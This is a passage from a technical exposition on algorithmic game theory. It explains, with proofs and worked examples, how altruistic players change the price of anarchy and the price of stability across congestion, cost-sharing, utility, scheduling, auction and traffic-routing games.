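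Each of the three players meets two others on its triple, counting a player once for each resource they share. If it moved alone to its pair, it would use fewer resources but meet three others by the same count. Everyone would be better off if everyone moved, but each altruist stays because moving alone would hurt the others.

A selfish player ignores this harm, which is why Chen and colleagues say that an altruistic player accepts more states of the game as stable. This is a tendency across the class and does not hold in every game. Altruists also count the relief they give to the players they leave behind, and where relief outweighs harm, altruism removes equilibria, as it removed the bad one in the two-driver game of the first section. The worst case over all linear congestion games rises because the class also contains games like the circular one, where harm outweighs relief.

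### The best equilibrium improves

If altruists accept more outcomes as stable, good outcomes should also be easier to keep stable. Chen and colleagues confirm this for players with the same altruism level α, showing that the price of stability is at most 2/(1+α).

The proof uses the potential (1−α)·Φ + α·C, where Φ is Rosenthal's potential. With delays equal to x, Φ is half the sum of z² + z over the resources, so the altruistic potential works out to

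(1+α)/2·C(s) + (1−α)/2·Σₑ zₑ.

The sum of the zₑ lies between 0 and C(s), because z ≤ z² for whole numbers. The potential of any profile s therefore lies between (1+α)/2·C(s) and C(s). A profile s that minimizes the potential is an equilibrium. Its potential is at least (1+α)/2·C(s) and at most that of the optimum o, which is at most C(o). Hence C(s) ≤ 2/(1+α)·C(o).

Bilò (2013) found the exact value in *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context*. On the α scale it is (√3+1)/(√3+α), which equals the known 1.577 for selfish players and falls to 1 at full altruism.

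| α | λ | μ | Price of anarchy | Price of stability: simple bound | Price of stability: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.67 | 1.6 | 1.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.17 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Bilò observes that the price of stability always falls slightly more than the price of anarchy rises. The two numbers are worst cases over different games, so this is not necessarily a net gain. Altruism improves the guarantee when an authority can propose an outcome, but weakens it when the players reach an equilibrium on their own.

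### Why full altruism is not enough

At α = 1 every player minimizes the social cost, but the price of anarchy can still exceed 1 because each player can change only its own strategy. A pure Nash equilibrium is then a profile that no single player can improve by switching strategies, which in optimization is called a local minimum. A program that searched for a good profile by changing one player's strategy at a time could stop at the same place. Chen and colleagues point out that the price of anarchy at α = 1 is what computer scientists call the locality gap, the ratio of the social cost at the worst local minimum to the social cost at the global minimum.

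In the circular game, let the h resources have delay 1.9x and let all three players be fully altruistic. The social cost depends on how many players use their own pairs:

- with nobody on its own pair, it is 25.8;
- with one player, 25.9;
- with two players, 20.2;
- with all three, 8.7.

In the first of these outcomes, any single move would raise the total cost slightly, so nobody moves and the cost stays at almost three times the optimum. Two players moving together would cut it by more than a fifth, but the altruists have no way to coordinate.

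More concern for others also makes the bound worse. Above ξ = 1/2, which is full altruism on the scale of Caragiannis and colleagues, the price of anarchy is (2−ξ)/(1−ξ). It reaches 5 when others' costs count three times as much as one's own, and it grows without limit as ξ approaches 1, because players who ignore their own costs have no reason to leave a very slow resource that nobody else is using. Bilò shows that the price of stability rises again in this range, from 1 to about 1.73 at the same three-to-one weighting, and it too grows without limit.

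### Players with different levels

The theorem allows different levels, but the calculation for linear delays has to change. In the sum over resources, αᵢ multiplies both the harm a player does by joining and the relief it gives by leaving, and these have opposite signs. Let α̂ be the highest level in the population and α̌ the lowest. To be safe, Chen and colleagues use α̂ for all the harm and α̌ for all the relief. This gives λ = (5+2α̂+2α̌)/3 and μ = (1+α̂−2α̌)/3, so the price of anarchy is at most

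(5+2α̂+2α̌)/(2−α̂+2α̌).

When all players have the same level, the formula gives the earlier bound. When some players are selfish and the others have level 1/2, the bound is 4. When some are selfish and the others fully altruistic, it is 7. The bound depends only on the lowest and highest levels, so adding one full altruist to a thousand selfish players raises it from 2.5 to 7. This suggests that the formula is too pessimistic.

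It is an upper bound, and it isn't tight. Bilò proved a better one for pure equilibria. With ξ̂ and ξ̌ for the highest and lowest levels on the ξ scale, it is

(5+2ξ̂−3ξ̌)/(2−ξ̂).

For a mix of selfish players and full altruists, ξ̂ is 1/2 and ξ̌ is 0, and the bound is 4 instead of 7. The bound improves because converting to ξ divides each player's perceived cost by 1+αᵢ. This changes no decision, but it stops altruists from counting for more than selfish players in the sum of all players' equilibrium conditions.

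Bilò states the result for pure equilibria, but the argument uses only each player's unwillingness to switch to the fixed strategy oᵢ, so it also covers coarse correlated equilibria. On the ξ scale, a resource with m other users has a perceived price of m + 1 − ξᵢ. Not gaining from the switch to oᵢ means that, on average over the equilibrium,

Σ (zₑ − ξᵢ) over the resources in sᵢ ≤ Σ (zₑ + 1 − ξᵢ) over the resources in oᵢ.

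Resources that belong to both strategies add one more unit to the right side than to the left, so including them is harmless. Now add up the players, using ξᵢ ≤ 1/2 on the left and ξᵢ ≥ 0 on the right. On average, the sum over all resources of

z² − z/2 − yz − y

is at most zero. For whole numbers y and z, it is also true that

z² ≤ 4y² + 2·(z² − z/2 − yz − y),

because the difference between the two sides is z² − (2y+1)z + 4y² − 2y. This is z(z−1) for y = 0 and (z−1)(z−2) for y = 1, and it has no real roots for y ≥ 2. Summing over the resources and taking averages gives E[C(s)] ≤ 4·C(o).

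So for any mix of altruism levels between 0 and 1, the price of anarchy is at most 4, for learners as well as for players at a pure equilibrium. The worst case is at least 3, because one can take the worst game for full altruists and add a selfish player who has a road of its own with almost no delay. Bilò found no example that matches the upper bound, so the exact value is somewhere between 3 and 4.

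## Finding out whether a game class gets worse, stays the same or improves

In linear congestion games, the price of anarchy rises as players become more altruistic. Chen and colleagues found that, across games with finitely many players, altruism can raise the price of anarchy without limit, leave it unchanged, or lower it to 1. The effect depends on how one player's change of strategy affects the others, and on whether players can repair a bad outcome one change at a time.

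### Sharing the price of a facility

In a fair cost-sharing game, each facility has a fixed price that its users split equally. An extra user therefore makes the facility cheaper for everyone else, the opposite of what happens on a congested road. These games model private investment in shared infrastructure. The social cost is the total price of all facilities in use.

Suppose ten selfish players each need one of two facilities, which cost 1 and 10, and the users of a facility split its cost equally. If all ten use the more expensive one, each pays 1. A player who switched to the cheaper one would use it alone and also pay 1, so nobody has a reason to switch, and the group spends ten times what it needs to. In these games, the price of anarchy with n selfish players is already n.

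Now suppose all ten players have altruism level 1/2 and the more expensive facility costs 20. Each player pays 2 and perceives a cost of ½·2 + ½·20 = 11. A player who leaves pays only 1, but the group now pays 21 for both facilities, so the perceived cost is still ½·1 + ½·21 = 11. Nobody leaves, and the group spends 20 times the optimum. Selfish players would leave to pay 1 instead of 2. An altruist who leaves also saves 1 but raises the other nine players' total cost from 18 to 20, and half of that increase cancels the saving.

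Chen and colleagues prove that the ratio can never exceed n/(1−α̂), where α̂ is the highest altruism level among the players. In the example this is 10 ÷ ½ = 20. The proof uses the smoothness condition of the previous section, in which player i's term can be written as

(1−αᵢ)·Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·[C(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − C(s)] + αᵢ·Cᵢ(s).

When player i switches to oᵢ, the social cost rises by at most the price of the facilities that nobody was using, and player i pays that price alone. The bracket, and therefore the sum of the first two terms, is at most Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ). That cost is at most n·Cᵢ(o), because a player pays at least 1/n of the price of each of its facilities in o and at most the full price after switching. Summed over the players, the first two terms are at most n·C(o) and the third is at most α̂·C(s), so λ = n and μ = α̂.

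At full altruism, the price of anarchy has no upper bound. The more expensive facility can have any cost, because a player who leaves it adds 1 to the total cost and saves nothing.

The formula depends only on the highest altruism level, so a single full altruist among selfish players makes it infinite. In a pure equilibrium, however, the total cost in this case is at most 2n−1 times the optimum. Each selfish player pays at most C(o), since it could switch to its optimal strategy and pay for everything in it alone. Players who share a facility pay equal amounts for it, so the altruist pays no more on shared facilities than the selfish players pay in total, which is at most (n−1)C(o). The facilities that the altruist uses alone cost at most C(o) together, or it would switch. With two full altruists, the loss can be unlimited, because each stays on an expensive facility as long as the other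 does.

The best equilibrium improves with altruism, as it does in linear congestion games. If all players have altruism level α, the price of stability is at most (1−α)Hₙ + α, where Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For ten players, this bound is 2.93 when they are selfish, 1.96 at α = 1/2 and 1 at full altruism. The proof again uses the potential (1−α)·Φ + α·C, which here lies between C(s) and ((1−α)Hₙ + α)·C(s).

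### Covering as much as possible

Adrian Vetta introduced valid utility games in 2002. Each player picks a set of elements, such as places to open a shop, and receives a payoff. The welfare W depends only on the union of all the picks. Adding an element never lowers W, and W is submodular, which means that an element adds no more to a set than to any of its subsets. Each player's payoff is at least the amount by which welfare would fall if the player dropped out, and the payoffs sum to at most the welfare.

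With selfish players, the worst equilibrium has at least half the maximum welfare, a price of anarchy of 2. Chen and colleagues show that it is exactly 2 for every altruism vector, that is, for every list of levels (α₁, …, αₙ) between 0 and 1. In the smoothness condition for payoffs, player i's term is

(1−αᵢ)·Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·[W(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − W(s) + Πᵢ(s)].

Here ∅ᵢ means that player i drops out. By the rule about payoffs, Πᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is at least W(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − W(∅ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), the amount that oᵢ adds to what the others have picked. The rule also gives Πᵢ(s) ≥ W(s) − W(∅ᵢ, s₋ᵢ), so the bracket is at least the same amount. The whole term is therefore at least this amount, whatever the value of αᵢ.

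To sum over the players, we start from the union of all picks in s and add each player's optimal picks in turn. By submodularity, each step raises welfare by at most the amount just defined for that player. Together, the steps raise welfare from W(s) to at least W(o), so these amounts sum to at least W(o) − W(s). This is smoothness with λ = μ = 1, so every equilibrium has at least λ/(1+μ) = 1/2 of the maximum welfare.

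A game with two players shows why altruism doesn't help. There are two villages and two doctors, and welfare is the number of villages that have a doctor. The first doctor can work in either village and always earns 1. The second can work only in village 1 or stay at home, and earns 1 if the first doctor is in village 2 and nothing otherwise. Suppose the first doctor works in village 1 and the second stays at home. Welfare is 1, although 2 is possible. If the first doctor moves to village 2, welfare and that doctor's income both stay at 1. If the second doctor goes to village 1 instead, welfare stays at 1 and the second doctor still earns nothing. Neither move changes welfare or the moving doctor's income, so the outcome is an equilibrium at every altruism level.

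Altruism doesn't improve the guaranteed factor of 2. Chen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by Avrim Blum and colleagues, who showed that the factor still holds if players who behave arbitrarily join the game.

### Choosing one resource from a common list

In a symmetric singleton congestion game, every player picks one resource from the same set. Examples are jobs that each need one of several machines, and the two drivers of the first section. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that with linear delays and a common altruism level α, the price of anarchy of pure equilibria is 4/(3+α). It falls from 4/3 for selfish players to 1 for full altruists.

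The two-driver game reaches this value if the wide road takes 2+α hours and the narrow road still takes as many hours as it has drivers. If both drivers use the narrow road, each perceives a cost of 2+2α. A driver who moves to the wide road travels for 2+α hours while the other travels for one, so the mover's perceived cost is still 2+2α. Both therefore stay, and they spend 4 hours in total, when taking different roads would use only 3+α. At α = 1/2 the ratio is about 1.14. The ratio falls as α grows, because the wide road must be slower to keep more altruistic drivers off it, and they then lose less time by not using it.

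Full altruists always reach the optimum in these games, even with nonlinear delays, provided that the total delay x·d(x) on each resource is convex. Each additional user then adds at least as much to the total as the one before. If the distribution of players is not optimal, some resource has too many users and another too few, and moving one player from the first to the second doesn't raise the total. A series of such moves leads to the optimum, and at least one of them must lower the total, so a full altruist who could make that move would do so. In the circular game of the previous section, each strategy uses several resources, and players can lower the total only by moving together.

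The common list of options also matters, since the general bound of (5+4α)/(2+α) is tight for single-resource games in which players have different options.

When a share ᾱ of the players is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, Chen and colleagues prove that the price of anarchy of pure equilibria is at most (4−2ᾱ)/(3−ᾱ). With half the players altruistic, this is 1.2. The proof separates the resources that have at least one altruistic user from those that only selfish players use. Resources with an altruist carry no more users than they do in some optimal profile, so the inefficiency comes from the resources used only by selfish players, where the usual bound of 4/3 applies. These resources account for only a limited part of the total cost, because a selfish player could move to a resource with an altruist. Its cost there would be at most twice the current cost of each user of that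 resource, so its present cost cannot be higher than that.

None of this improvement carries over to mixed equilibria. Suppose m players each choose uniformly at random among m identical resources with delay x. A player then shares its resource with (m−1)/m others on average, so its expected delay is 2 − 1/m, while the optimum gives everyone a delay of 1. With ten players the ratio is 1.9. If all the others randomize in this way, every resource gives the remaining player the same expected delay and adds the same expected delay for the others. The player therefore has no better choice at any altruism level, and the random choices remain an equilibrium.

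A smoothness proof also covers mixed equilibria, so it can't give a bound below 2 for this class. The gain from altruism depends on players reaching a pure equilibrium. They will reach one if they switch to better strategies one at a time, as the potential function for linear delays shows, but low regret alone doesn't guarantee it.

### Games in which altruism changes nothing

Chen and colleagues ended their paper by asking what makes valid utility games immune to altruism. Rahn and Schäfer (2013), in *Bounding the Inefficiency of Altruism Through Social Contribution Games*, found an answer in a class where each player pays exactly the cost that the player's presence causes society:

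Cᵢ(s) = C(s) − C(∅ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Under this rule, a second driver on the narrow road of the two-driver game would have a cost of 3, with 2 for the driver's own delay and 1 for the extra hour the driver causes the other.

Rearranging the definition shows that C(s) − Cᵢ(s), the part of the social cost that player i doesn't bear, equals C(∅ᵢ, s₋ᵢ). This is the social cost if i stayed out, so i's choice doesn't affect it. In the smoothness condition, αᵢ multiplies only the change in this quantity, which is zero. The condition is therefore the same for every altruism vector, and so is the robust price of anarchy. The argument also works for negative levels, so spite doesn't change the bound either. The equilibria stay the same too, because altruism only adds a term to each player's perceived cost that doesn't depend on that player's own choice.

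Few games have this form exactly, but Rahn and Schäfer show how to use it for others. They call a game social contribution bounded if each player pays at most the cost that the player causes:

Cᵢ(s) ≤ C(s) − C(∅ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Congestion games satisfy this, because each driver experiences their own delay and also slows others down. Replacing each player's cost with the right-hand side gives a social contribution game, and any smoothness bound for that game holds for the original game at every altruism vector with entries between 0 and 1.

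The proof takes two lines. In the original game, player i's term in the smoothness condition is

(1−αᵢ)·Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) + αᵢ·[C(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − (C(s) − Cᵢ(s))].

Applying the boundedness condition at the profile after the switch gives Cᵢ(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ C(oᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − C(∅ᵢ, s₋ᵢ). Applying it at s gives the same upper bound for the bracket. The term is a weighted average of the two, so it has this upper bound too, and the same λ and μ hold for the original game.

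For valid utility games, this gives a shorter proof of the factor of 2. The payoff rule is the boundedness condition with the inequality reversed, because it applies to payoffs instead of costs, and the corresponding social contribution game is also a valid utility game.

Cost-sharing games fail the condition. In the example above, each of the ten players pays 2 for the expensive facility, but no single player adds to the total cost, since the other nine would have to buy it anyway. This allows the price of anarchy to grow without limit.

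The reduction gives one bound for all altruism vectors, so it can limit the damage from altruism but can't show an improvement. The bound can also be loose. For linear congestion games it is 17/3, while the argument based on Bilò's method in the previous section gives 4. The value 17/3 is exact in a wider model, where each player gives every other player a separate weight. For polynomial delays of high degree p, Rahn and Schäfer show that the bound is at most about 1+p times the bound for selfish players.

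### Scheduling jobs on machines

In min-sum scheduling, each player picks a machine for their job, aiming to minimize its completion time. Each job has a weight that reflects its importance, and the social cost is the weighted sum of all completion times. Each machine runs its jobs one at a time, in increasing order of the ratio of processing time to weight, which is known as Smith's rule.

A job has its own weighted completion time and also delays every job that runs after it on the same machine. If each job's processing time can differ from machine to machine, the price of anarchy for selfish owners is 4. Rahn and Schäfer show that the corresponding social contribution game is smooth with λ = 2 and μ = 1/2, which again gives 4. They reuse an inequality that Richard Cole and colleagues used to bound the selfish case, which has enough slack to cover the delay of later jobs as well.

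The result requires that a job never has a higher weight than a job that runs after it. Jobs of equal weight satisfy this condition. Without it, owners can do great harm by caring about unimportant jobs. Suppose there are ten machines, ten important jobs of weight 1 and ninety unimportant jobs of weight 0, and each job takes an hour. The important jobs all queue on one machine and finish after 1, 2, … and 10 hours, for a social cost of 55. The other nine machines have ten unimportant jobs each. Suppose also that the owners of the important jobs care about the owners of the unimportant ones as much as about themselves. An important job that moved to another machine would finish after one hour but delay ten unimportant jobs by an hour each. Its owner would perceive a cost of 11, compared with at most 10 for staying, so nobody moves. Putting one important job on each machine would reduce the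 social cost to 10. In the same example with m machines, the ratio between the two social costs is (m+1)/2, which grows without limit as m increases.

For identical machines and equal weights, Rahn and Schäfer prove an exact bound of 3/2 − 1/(2m) for selfish owners on m machines and a bound of 2 for owners with any regard for each other. Every hour that one job waits is an hour of delay that another job causes. Counting the delay that jobs cause as well as the delay they suffer therefore roughly doubles the total:

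sum of the costs caused = 2 × (sum of completion times) − (sum of processing times).

In the selfish proof, each job switches to a machine picked at random. The completion times after these switches sum to at most C(o) plus (1/2 − 1/(2m)) times the sum of processing times. The relation between the two sums still holds on average after such switches, so doubling this bound and subtracting the sum of processing times leaves at most 2·C(o).

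The true value for altruistic owners lies between the two bounds. The worst case for selfish owners has m jobs of equal length, each on a random machine. It remains an equilibrium under altruism for the same reason as in the singleton games. Altruism therefore can't improve the worst case, but it's not known whether altruism makes it worse.

### Bidding for a single item

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. The social welfare is the winner's value for the item, and Rahn and Schäfer assume that nobody bids more than their value. If the winner values the item at 10 and the runner-up values it at 7 but bids 6, the winner's payoff is 4. The winner adds 3 to welfare, since the item would otherwise go to the runner-up. A winner's payoff is always at least what they add to welfare, because bids don't exceed values, and losers get nothing and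 add nothing. The reduction therefore applies and gives a price of anarchy of at most 2 for every altruism vector, the same as the smoothness bound for selfish bidders.

This bound is loose for altruists who weigh their own payoff against welfare. If someone with a lower value would otherwise win the item, the bidder who values it most can raise both their own payoff and the welfare by bidding their true value. So in equilibrium the item always goes to the bidder who values it most.

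Things change if bidders care about each other's payoffs instead of the welfare, because the payoffs leave out the money that the seller receives. Suppose two bidders value the item at 1 and 2 and care about each other as much as about themselves. If the first bids 1 and the second bids 0, the first gets the item for free and their payoffs add up to 1. If the second bids 2 instead, the second wins and pays 1, and the payoffs still add up to 1. The second bidder therefore has no reason to outbid the first, and the item stays with the bidder who values it half as much. The factor of 2 is exact here. Before applying any of these bounds, one has to check whose gains the altruists count.

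### The worst mix of players

Most of these bounds for mixed populations don't identify the worst mix. Chen and colleagues prove that the robust price of anarchy is always at its worst in some population where every player is either completely selfish or completely altruistic.

The reason is that the altruism levels enter the smoothness condition linearly. Suppose a class of games is smooth with constants λ₁ and μ₁ for one altruism vector and with λ₂ and μ₂ for another. Averaging the two inequalities shows that it is smooth for the vector halfway between them, with the averaged constants. The new bound is

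(λ₁ + λ₂) / ((1−μ₁) + (1−μ₂)),

which always lies between the two old ones. For linear congestion games, the constants are 5/3 and 1/3 for selfish players and 3 and 0 for full altruists. Their averages are 7/3 and 1/6, which give a bound of 2.8, the value at α = 1/2.

The same argument works for any weighted average, so the robust price of anarchy at a point between two altruism vectors is never higher than at the worse of the two. This property is called quasiconvexity. The robust price of anarchy need not be convex, and for linear congestion games it isn't, since 2.8 is more than the average of 2.5 and 3.

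With three players, the altruism vectors fill a cube whose corners are the vectors of zeros and ones. Every point in the cube is a weighted average of corners, so no point has a worse robust price of anarchy than the worst corner. If a class of games treats all n players alike, only the number of full altruists at a corner matters, so n+1 cases cover every possible population.

Two more facts follow for such classes. If all players share the same level, the robust price of anarchy is highest at α = 0 or α = 1. And a population with unequal levels never has a lower robust price of anarchy than a uniform one with the same average level, because reassigning the unequal levels to the players in every possible order gives vectors that all have the same robust price of anarchy and whose average is the uniform vector. The theorem concerns smoothness bounds, so it doesn't show that either fact holds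 for pure equilibria. The bounds for singleton games are consistent with the second fact, at 1.2 when half the players are full altruists and 1.14 when everyone has level 1/2.

The table compares the atomic classes. Unless it mentions pure equilibria, a bound also covers mixed and coarse correlated equilibria, and hence no-regret learners.

| Class of games | Selfish players | Altruistic players | Worst case as altruism rises |
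|---|---|---|---|
| Linear congestion | 5/2 | (5+4α)/(2+α) at a common level; at most 4 for any mix | Worse, up to 3 at a common level |
| Fair cost-sharing, n players | n | At most n/(1−α̂); exact at a common level | Worse, without limit |
| Valid utility | 2 | 2 for any mix | Unchanged |
| Social contribution | Depends on the game | Same as for selfish players | Unchanged |
| Second-price auction, one item | At most 2 | At most 2 | Bound unchanged |
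| Min-sum scheduling, machine-dependent times, with the weight condition | 4 | At most 4 | No worse than 4 |
| Min-sum scheduling, m identical machines, equal weights | 3/2 − 1/(2m) | Between 3/2 − 1/(2m) and 2 | No better; possibly worse |
| Symmetric singleton linear congestion, pure equilibria | 4/3 | 4/(3+α) at a common level; at most (4−2ᾱ)/(3−ᾱ) with a share ᾱ of full altruists | Better, down to 1 |
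| Symmetric singleton linear congestion, mixed equilibria | At least 2 − 1/m with m players | At least 2 − 1/m with m players | Never falls below 2 − 1/m |

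## Routing traffic that is altruistic throughout or only in part

Altruism raises the worst-case price of anarchy in linear congestion games with finitely many players, but lowers it in traffic made up of countless drivers who all have the same altruism level. Chen and colleagues prove the second result for every network in which the total delay x·d(x) on each road is a convex function of its traffic x, a condition they call semiconvexity.

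The difference arises because the total travel time is then a convex function of how the traffic divides, so whenever the division isn't optimal, moving a small share of drivers towards the optimal one lowers the total. Full altruists therefore never get stuck at a poor division, unlike the three players of the circular game, who must each move entirely or not at all.

### When every driver is equally altruistic

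An α-altruist perceives the cost of a road with traffic x as d(x) + α·x·d′(x). As with selfish drivers, the equilibrium minimizes a potential, which adds up the area under each road's perceived-cost curve:

Φ(f) = Σₑ ∫₀^fₑ [dₑ(t) + α·t·d′ₑ(t)] dt.

At α = 1 the bracket is the derivative of t·dₑ(t), so the potential equals the social cost C(f). A smaller α shrinks only the second term, so Φ(f) always lies between α·C(f) and C(f). For an equilibrium f and an optimum o, it follows that

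α·C(f) ≤ Φ(f) ≤ Φ(o) ≤ C(o),

and the price of anarchy is at most 1/α. If all drivers give other people's time a tenth of the weight of their own, the worst case is 10, however steep the delays. Selfish drivers have no such limit.

A sharper bound comes from a two-road network like Pigou's. Suppose traffic r fills a road with delay d, and the only alternative is a road with a constant delay of d(r) + α·r·d′(r). Call this constant D. It is exactly high enough that no α-altruist gains by leaving the first road. A planner would leave only x of the traffic there. The anarchy value σ is the largest possible ratio of the two costs,

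r·d(r) / [x·d(x) + (r−x)·D],

over all r, all x and all the delay functions under consideration.

No network with these delay functions does worse than σ. The definition of σ says that on every road

x·d(x) ≥ r·d(r)/σ + (x−r)·D.

We set r to each road's equilibrium traffic and x to its optimal traffic, then sum the inequality over all roads. The left sides sum to C(o), and the first terms on the right sum to C(f)/σ. The last terms sum to the perceived cost of the optimal routes minus that of the equilibrium routes, with each road's perceived cost held at its equilibrium value. This difference can't be negative, because every driver is already on the route with the lowest perceived cost. So C(f) ≤ σ·C(o). This is a smoothness argument with λ = 1 and μ = 1 − 1/σ, so the bound extends to coarse correlated equilibria and to drivers who use no-regret learning.

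For the delay d(x) = x and r = 1, the denominator is x² + (1−x)(1+α). It is smallest at x = (1+α)/2, where it equals (3+2α−α²)/4. With linear delays the price of anarchy is therefore

4/(3+2α−α²),

which falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers to 1 for full altruists.

At α = 1/2 the worst network has two roads, one that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it and one that always takes an hour and a half. If everybody uses the first road, each trip takes an hour and each driver perceives a cost of 1 + ½·1 = 1.5. The second road has the same perceived cost, so nobody switches. In the optimum, three quarters of the drivers use the first road and the average trip takes 0.75² + 0.25·1.5 = 0.9375 hours, so the ratio is 1/0.9375 ≈ 1.067. In the atomic case, the worst ratio at the same altruism level is 2.8.

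Altruism can help more when delays are steeper. With polynomial delays of degree 4, the worst case is 2.15 for selfish drivers and 1.13 at α = 1/2. Chen and colleagues say that their polynomial bound approaches 1/α as the degree grows, but their formula approaches 1/(α(1−ln α)), which is 1.18 at α = 1/2, not 2. The bound of 1/α is still the best possible for semiconvex delays in general, because delays with a sharp threshold come arbitrarily close to it.

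Suppose, for example, that a road takes no time until 99% of the drivers use it, and that its delay then rises linearly to one hour when everyone does. The slope of that rise is 100, so drivers with α = 1/2 perceive a cost of 1 + ½·100 = 51 when all of them are on the road. If the only other road takes 51 hours, they all stay. Sending 1% of them on the other road would cut the average trip from one hour to 0.51 hours, a ratio of 1.96.

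### Unequal altruism on parallel roads

When drivers differ, the guarantee depends on the shape of the network. The favourable case is a set of parallel roads that are all open to everybody. Write σ(α) for the anarchy value at altruism level α, and suppose that a share rᵢ of the drivers has level αᵢ. For convex delays, Chen and colleagues show that the price of anarchy of pure equilibria is at most

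1 / (r₁/σ(α₁) + r₂/σ(α₂) + …),

the harmonic mean of the anarchy values. In equilibrium, less altruistic drivers are on roads that are at least as fast as those of more altruistic drivers. The least altruistic group, whose choices are the least efficient, therefore accounts for no more than its share of the total travel time, and the proof repeats this argument for one group after another.

If half the drivers are full altruists, the other half are selfish and delays are linear, the bound on the price of anarchy is 1/(½·¾ + ½·1) = 1.143, compared with 1.333 when nobody is altruistic. A network of two roads reaches this bound. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and the wide road always takes half an hour. The selfish half of the drivers take the narrow road, which then also takes half an hour. The altruists count the narrow road as taking a full hour and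 stay on the wide one. Everybody's trip takes 30 minutes, as it would without any altruists. In the optimum, a quarter of the drivers use the narrow road and the average trip takes 26 minutes and 15 seconds.

The altruists in this example have already left the narrow road, so they can do nothing more to shorten the average trip. If all drivers instead had altruism level 1/2, which keeps the average level the same, they would use the narrow road until 1.5x = 0.5. A third of them would take it, and the average trip would take 26 minutes and 40 seconds.

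For a given average level of altruism, the bound is lowest when all drivers have that level and highest when some are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish. This is because 1/σ(α) is concave. For a fixed delay function and fixed r and x, the ratio that defines σ has a denominator that is linear in α, so 1/σ is the minimum of many linear functions. With linear delays, 1/σ is 3/4 at α = 0, 15/16 at α = 1/2 and 1 at α = 1. Raising α from 0 to 1/2 therefore increases 1/σ three times as much as raising it from 1/2 to 1, so a planner who could move some altruism from the full altruists to the selfish drivers would improve the guarantee. If delays can be arbitrarily steep, 1/σ(α) is α, and the bound is one divided by the average level, whatever the distribution.

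### A few selfish drivers on a large network

None of this holds for networks in general. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, studied a central authority that routes a fixed share of the traffic before the selfish drivers choose. They constructed networks with a single origin and destination on which the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the size of the network, whatever the authority does. Altruistic drivers can't do better, because the authority could copy anything they do.

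The construction starts from many separate groups of drivers. In each group, selfish drivers have an incentive to take a route that puts a constant delay on drivers who would otherwise have none. An authority with a fixed share of the traffic can't control all the groups, so the total harm grows with their number. To turn this into a network with one origin and one destination, Bonifaci and colleagues connect the groups by roads whose delays act like capacity limits. The examples have to be large, because for a network of any given size, the authority can keep the ratio bounded by sending its own traffic along the slowest routes of the optimal plan.

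If every driver has an altruism level of 0.01, the price of anarchy is at most 100 on every network with semiconvex delays, but it has no upper bound if 99% of the drivers are fully altruistic and 1% are selfish.

### When altruists make traffic worse

Brown measures the harm altruists can do with the perversity index, the worst-case ratio, over a class of networks, of the total travel time at equilibrium when some drivers are altruists to the total when all are selfish. An index of 1 means that altruists never increase the total travel time. An unbounded price of anarchy doesn't show that altruists do harm, since all-selfish traffic also has an unbounded price of anarchy when delays are steep. The index never exceeds the price of anarchy of the mixed traffic, because the total travel time of selfish drivers is at least the optimum.

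Brown calculates it for full altruists and selfish drivers on series-parallel networks, which are built up from single roads by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. Some routes may be closed to some drivers. Delays are convex, and γ denotes the largest possible ratio of a road's perceived cost for a full altruist to its actual delay. The index is then exactly

1 + (γ−1)·m,

where m is the share of the altruists or the share of the selfish drivers, whichever is smaller. For polynomial delays of degree p, γ is p+1, so the index is 1 + p·m. It is highest when half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as either share approaches zero.

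Altruism does harm only if altruists accept longer trips and selfish drivers take up the space they leave, and the proof bounds each effect in turn. Let Λ be the trip time when everybody is selfish. On series-parallel networks, altruists never lengthen selfish drivers' trips, according to a result that Brown takes from Sekar and colleagues. An altruist always has a route with a perceived cost of at most γΛ, and so never spends longer than that on the road. If few drivers are altruists, few have trips longer than Λ. If few are selfish, the altruists' changes of route from the all-selfish equilibrium don't raise total travel time, and each selfish driver's change adds at most (γ−1)Λ.

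A network of three parallel roads reaches the bound. Road A always takes 2 hours. Road B takes 2x hours when a fraction x of the drivers uses it. Road C always takes 1 hour, but half of the drivers may not use it, perhaps because their vehicles are too heavy for a bridge.

1. Suppose everybody is selfish. The heavy vehicles take road B and the light ones road C. All trips take 1 hour.
2. Now let the drivers of the heavy vehicles become full altruists. They perceive road B as costing 4x, which is 2 when half the traffic is on it: one hour for their own trip and one for the delay they cause. Road A also costs 2, so they are willing to switch to it.
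3. Road B is now free. The light vehicles move there from road C, and when all of them have done so it takes 1 hour again.
4. Road B is as crowded as before, so the altruists still have no reason to return to it. They spend 2 hours on the road and the selfish drivers 1, an average of 1.5.

The altruists make their own trips an hour longer without helping anyone, because the selfish drivers already had an equally fast road of their own. The altruists don't consider who will take the space they free.

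The example has ties, so the altruists could stay on road B without any harm if the selfish drivers stayed on road C. But the harm doesn't depend on the ties. If road A takes 118 minutes and road C takes 62, the only equilibrium has an average travel time of 89 minutes with altruists and 62 without them.

Moderate altruism does less damage here. When half the traffic is on road B, drivers with α = 1/2 perceive its cost as 1.5 hours, so they would take road A only if it took at most 1.5 hours. The average travel time could then rise to at most 1.25 hours. The damage is greater when delays grow more steeply with traffic. If road B takes (2x)⁴ hours, it still takes 1 hour with half the traffic, but a full altruist perceives a cost of 5 hours. Road A can then take 5 hours, and the average rises to 3 hours.

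With linear delays, the index of 1.5 is higher than 4/3, the worst case for all-selfish traffic relative to the optimum. The worst case for mixed traffic is above 4/3 whenever between a third and two thirds of the drivers are selfish. This range widens as the degree of the delays increases, and for any mixture, the worst case exceeds that of all-selfish traffic if the delays are steep enough.

The table gives the worst-case ratios for polynomial delays. The first three columns of ratios compare the equilibrium with the optimum, and the last compares the equilibrium with all-selfish traffic.

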